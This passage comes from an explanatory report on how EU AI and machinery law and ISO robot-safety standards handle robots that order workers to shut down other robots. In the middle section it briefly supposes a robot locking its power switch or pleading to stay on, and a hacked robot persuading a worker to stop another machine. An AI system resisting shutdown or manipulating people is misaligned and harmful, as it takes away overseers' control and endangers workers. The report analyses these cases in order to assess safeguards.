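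If Article 14 covered a manager robot, the robot's human overseer could reject a shutdown order it gave. But the worker who hears the order may not be the overseer. According to a recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers should have the competence, training and authority for the role. An employer who wanted every operator to be able to refuse a robot's order would have to give all of them that authority.

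For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces on camera, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An employer could require the same for shutdown orders, but a second person without better information would not help much. Suppose a shutdown needed two operators, each of whom obeyed 40% of orders at random. They would carry out only 16% of the 1,000 orders in the example, leaving 756 faulty robots running and stopping 16 sound ones. If each operator judged correctly nine times out of ten, independently of the other, they would stop only one sound robot but leave 171 faulty ones running, which is still more than one careful operator would leave.

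Article 14 will probably not apply directly to most robots. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026. The law removed machinery from the products to which the requirements for high-risk systems apply directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. The law also postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

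Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticizes this change, arguing that workers can be seriously injured or killed when AI meant to protect them fails. However, the amendment directs the Commission to ensure a consistent level of protection, so workers' protection will depend largely on how the Commission drafts the new requirements.

Few machines may qualify as high-risk. The British Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) explains that a machine qualifies only if it is of a type that requires an outside safety assessment and its AI either serves a safety function or could endanger people if it fails. AI that only makes work more efficient does not count. A robot that assigns deliveries might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, but its makers could find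 this harder to argue if it also decided which machines were too dangerous to leave running.

Article 14 could also apply to AI that manages workers. The Act's list of sensitive uses includes AI that allocates tasks based on workers' behavior or personal traits. Such a system could be high-risk for that reason, whether or not it was part of a robot.

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2023), requires a machine to have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and stop controls must take priority over start controls. Most machines also need an emergency stop that works at all times and in every operating mode. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine. Where machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to halt related equipment that would be dangerous to leave running.

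These rules favor stopping when in doubt. A robot that locked its power switch to protect itself would break them. It is less clear whether a robot that pleaded to stay on would also break them, because the plea would delay the person rather than the machine. The Regulation requires controls to be positioned so that people can operate them safely "without hesitation or loss of time," but this rule concerns their placement and was probably not written to address operators who feel apologetic about switching off a robot.

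For autonomous mobile machines, the text on EUR-Lex defines a supervisor as a person, so a robot cannot fill that role. If the machine needs remote supervision, the supervisor may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see its working area directly or indirectly. The machine must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is off. These rules come close to making a person responsible for each robot, though that person may be far from the worker who hears another robot's order.

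The Regulation also requires some machines with self-evolving behavior to tell operators what they are going to do and why, which is close to giving operators a reason they can check. But the requirement concerns the machine's own planned actions, and telling a person to switch off a different machine may not count as such an action.

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), most of the Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, and machines placed on the EU market before then must comply with the older Machinery Directive of 2006. Many workplaces will therefore have some robots built under the old rules and others built under the new ones.

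ISO 10218 turns the general requirements into engineering ones. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of robot safety committees, explains that the 2025 edition makes an emergency stop and a protective stop mandatory. A protective stop happens automatically, for example when a sensor detects a person too close to the robot. The new edition also calls for a normal stop for routine use, such as the end of a shift, partly so that people do not misuse the emergency button. Since September 7, 2026, manufacturers who follow the standard can presume that they meet the requirements of the 2006 Directive that the standard covers.

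By default, the standard requires the protective stop to be more reliable than the emergency stop (performance level d rather than c, where e is the highest). The Machinery Regulation likewise treats emergency stops as a backup. An operator's reluctance to switch off a robot is therefore less dangerous where an automatic system will stop it before it hits someone. But a robot that keeps bringing the wrong part, or drives in circles in an empty aisle, may never trigger a protective stop, so a person has to decide whether to switch it off.

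The standard's second part, on installing robots, does not cover the hazards of movement when robots ride on mobile platforms or driverless trucks, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*. It is therefore most useful for robots working in a fixed area.

Neither Article 14 nor the Machinery Regulation's provisions on stopping, remote control and supervision mention a machine ordering a person to act against another machine. The contents list of ISO 10218-2 includes multi-robot operation, control from a single point and the reach of the emergency stop, but has no heading for such orders.

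The closest rules cover signals sent directly between machines. Under the Machinery Regulation, a remote-controlled machine must respond only to signals from the control units intended for it, and connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard. These rules would apply if one robot in a European warehouse sent another an unauthorized shutdown signal. If the first robot asked a worker to press the stop button instead, the second robot would register an ordinary human stop. A hacked or faulty robot with no access to another machine's controls could therefore still have it shut down by persuading someone who has access.

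### How mixed fleets work in 2026

Companies that run robots from several manufacturers usually coordinate them through software. Control Design's *InOrbit.AI demonstrates multi-vendor robot orchestration and physical AI at Automate 2026* (2026) describes a trade-show demonstration involving eight robotics companies. The fleet included cleaning robots, machines that carry materials, and robots from Unitree, which makes humanoid and four-legged models. This is the software company's own announcement, so it is good evidence of the system's purpose but weak evidence of how well it works.

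InOrbit's software runs on top of the programs that each manufacturer supplies for its own robots. It takes orders from a business's warehouse and production systems, turns them into tasks for particular robots, and manages traffic so that the robots do not get in each other's way. Staff can ask for information or start a robot's mission in ordinary language, including by voice. People therefore instruct the robots through the software, and the announcement does not describe any robot directing staff.

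Warehouses have long used software that directs human pickers to their next item through a headset or screen. These routine orders are very different from an instruction to shut down another machine. Wright and colleagues mention robots directing human coworkers in warehouses only as a possibility. They also cite an experiment by Gombolay and colleagues in which people in mixed human-robot teams were willing to let robots assign tasks. It isn't clear whether any commercial fleet has a robot that orders staff to switch off another.

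There may be little need for software to order an operator to switch off a robot. Software that can send a robot on a mission can presumably also call it back, so a person's help would be needed mainly when the robot had stopped responding. The operator could then judge the order more easily by trying to contact the robot from another control station. If that worked, the fault might lie in the first connection.

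Mixed fleets could still produce conflicting reports. The demonstration also served as a reference for ISO 21423, a draft standard for communication between robots, fleet managers and business systems. The draft, which was out for a vote at the time of the show, allows several fleet managers to operate side by side. One company's fleet manager might then report that another company's robot was blocking an aisle, while the robot's own fleet manager reported that it was working normally. An operator who received both messages would need to know which fleet manager took priority.

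Robots from different manufacturers also resemble the strangers in the Chicago experiment. If that result holds in workplaces, staff might be more willing to act against another manufacturer's robot than against one from the same family. A robot's manufacturer would be a poor reason to switch it off, since the name doesn't indicate which robot is faulty.

### Would trained operators behave differently?

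A factory manager could reasonably object that the Chicago experiment used toy robots and visitors to a research center. A palm-sized robot driving in circles endangers no one, and participants lost nothing if their tower took longer to build. They spent about half an hour on the study and had no shutdown procedure to follow. Trained operators would know where the switch was and how to recognize a fault, and they might be disciplined for leaving a dangerous machine on.

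Operators also learn from experience. They have good reason to trust the next shutdown order if 45 of the last 50 were correct, and to doubt it if most were false alarms. In the picture game, players were less likely to follow the robots again after a wrong answer. Participants in Chicago had no such record, so neither 20% nor 40% is a sensible forecast for a factory.

Still, training may not change people's behavior as an employer expects. Military training did not make the US Air Force cadets noticeably more compliant with robot coaches than civilians were. Specific instruction from an employer might work better, but it would have to cover when to refuse a robot's order as well as when to follow it.

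Experience could also increase the reluctance seen in Chicago. Visitors knew the robots for half an hour, while an operator may work beside the same machine for years and become attached to it, which would make the operator more likely to leave it on when it is faulty. But the operator would also know its usual quirks and be better at telling a real fault from a slow start, which would help prevent both that mistake and switching off a working robot.

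Trained operators in a workplace face the same trade-off between the two mistakes whenever they cannot tell a good order from a bad one. A test in an industrial simulator, with orders against both faulty and sound robots, could show whether training makes people better at judging those orders or only more willing to follow them.
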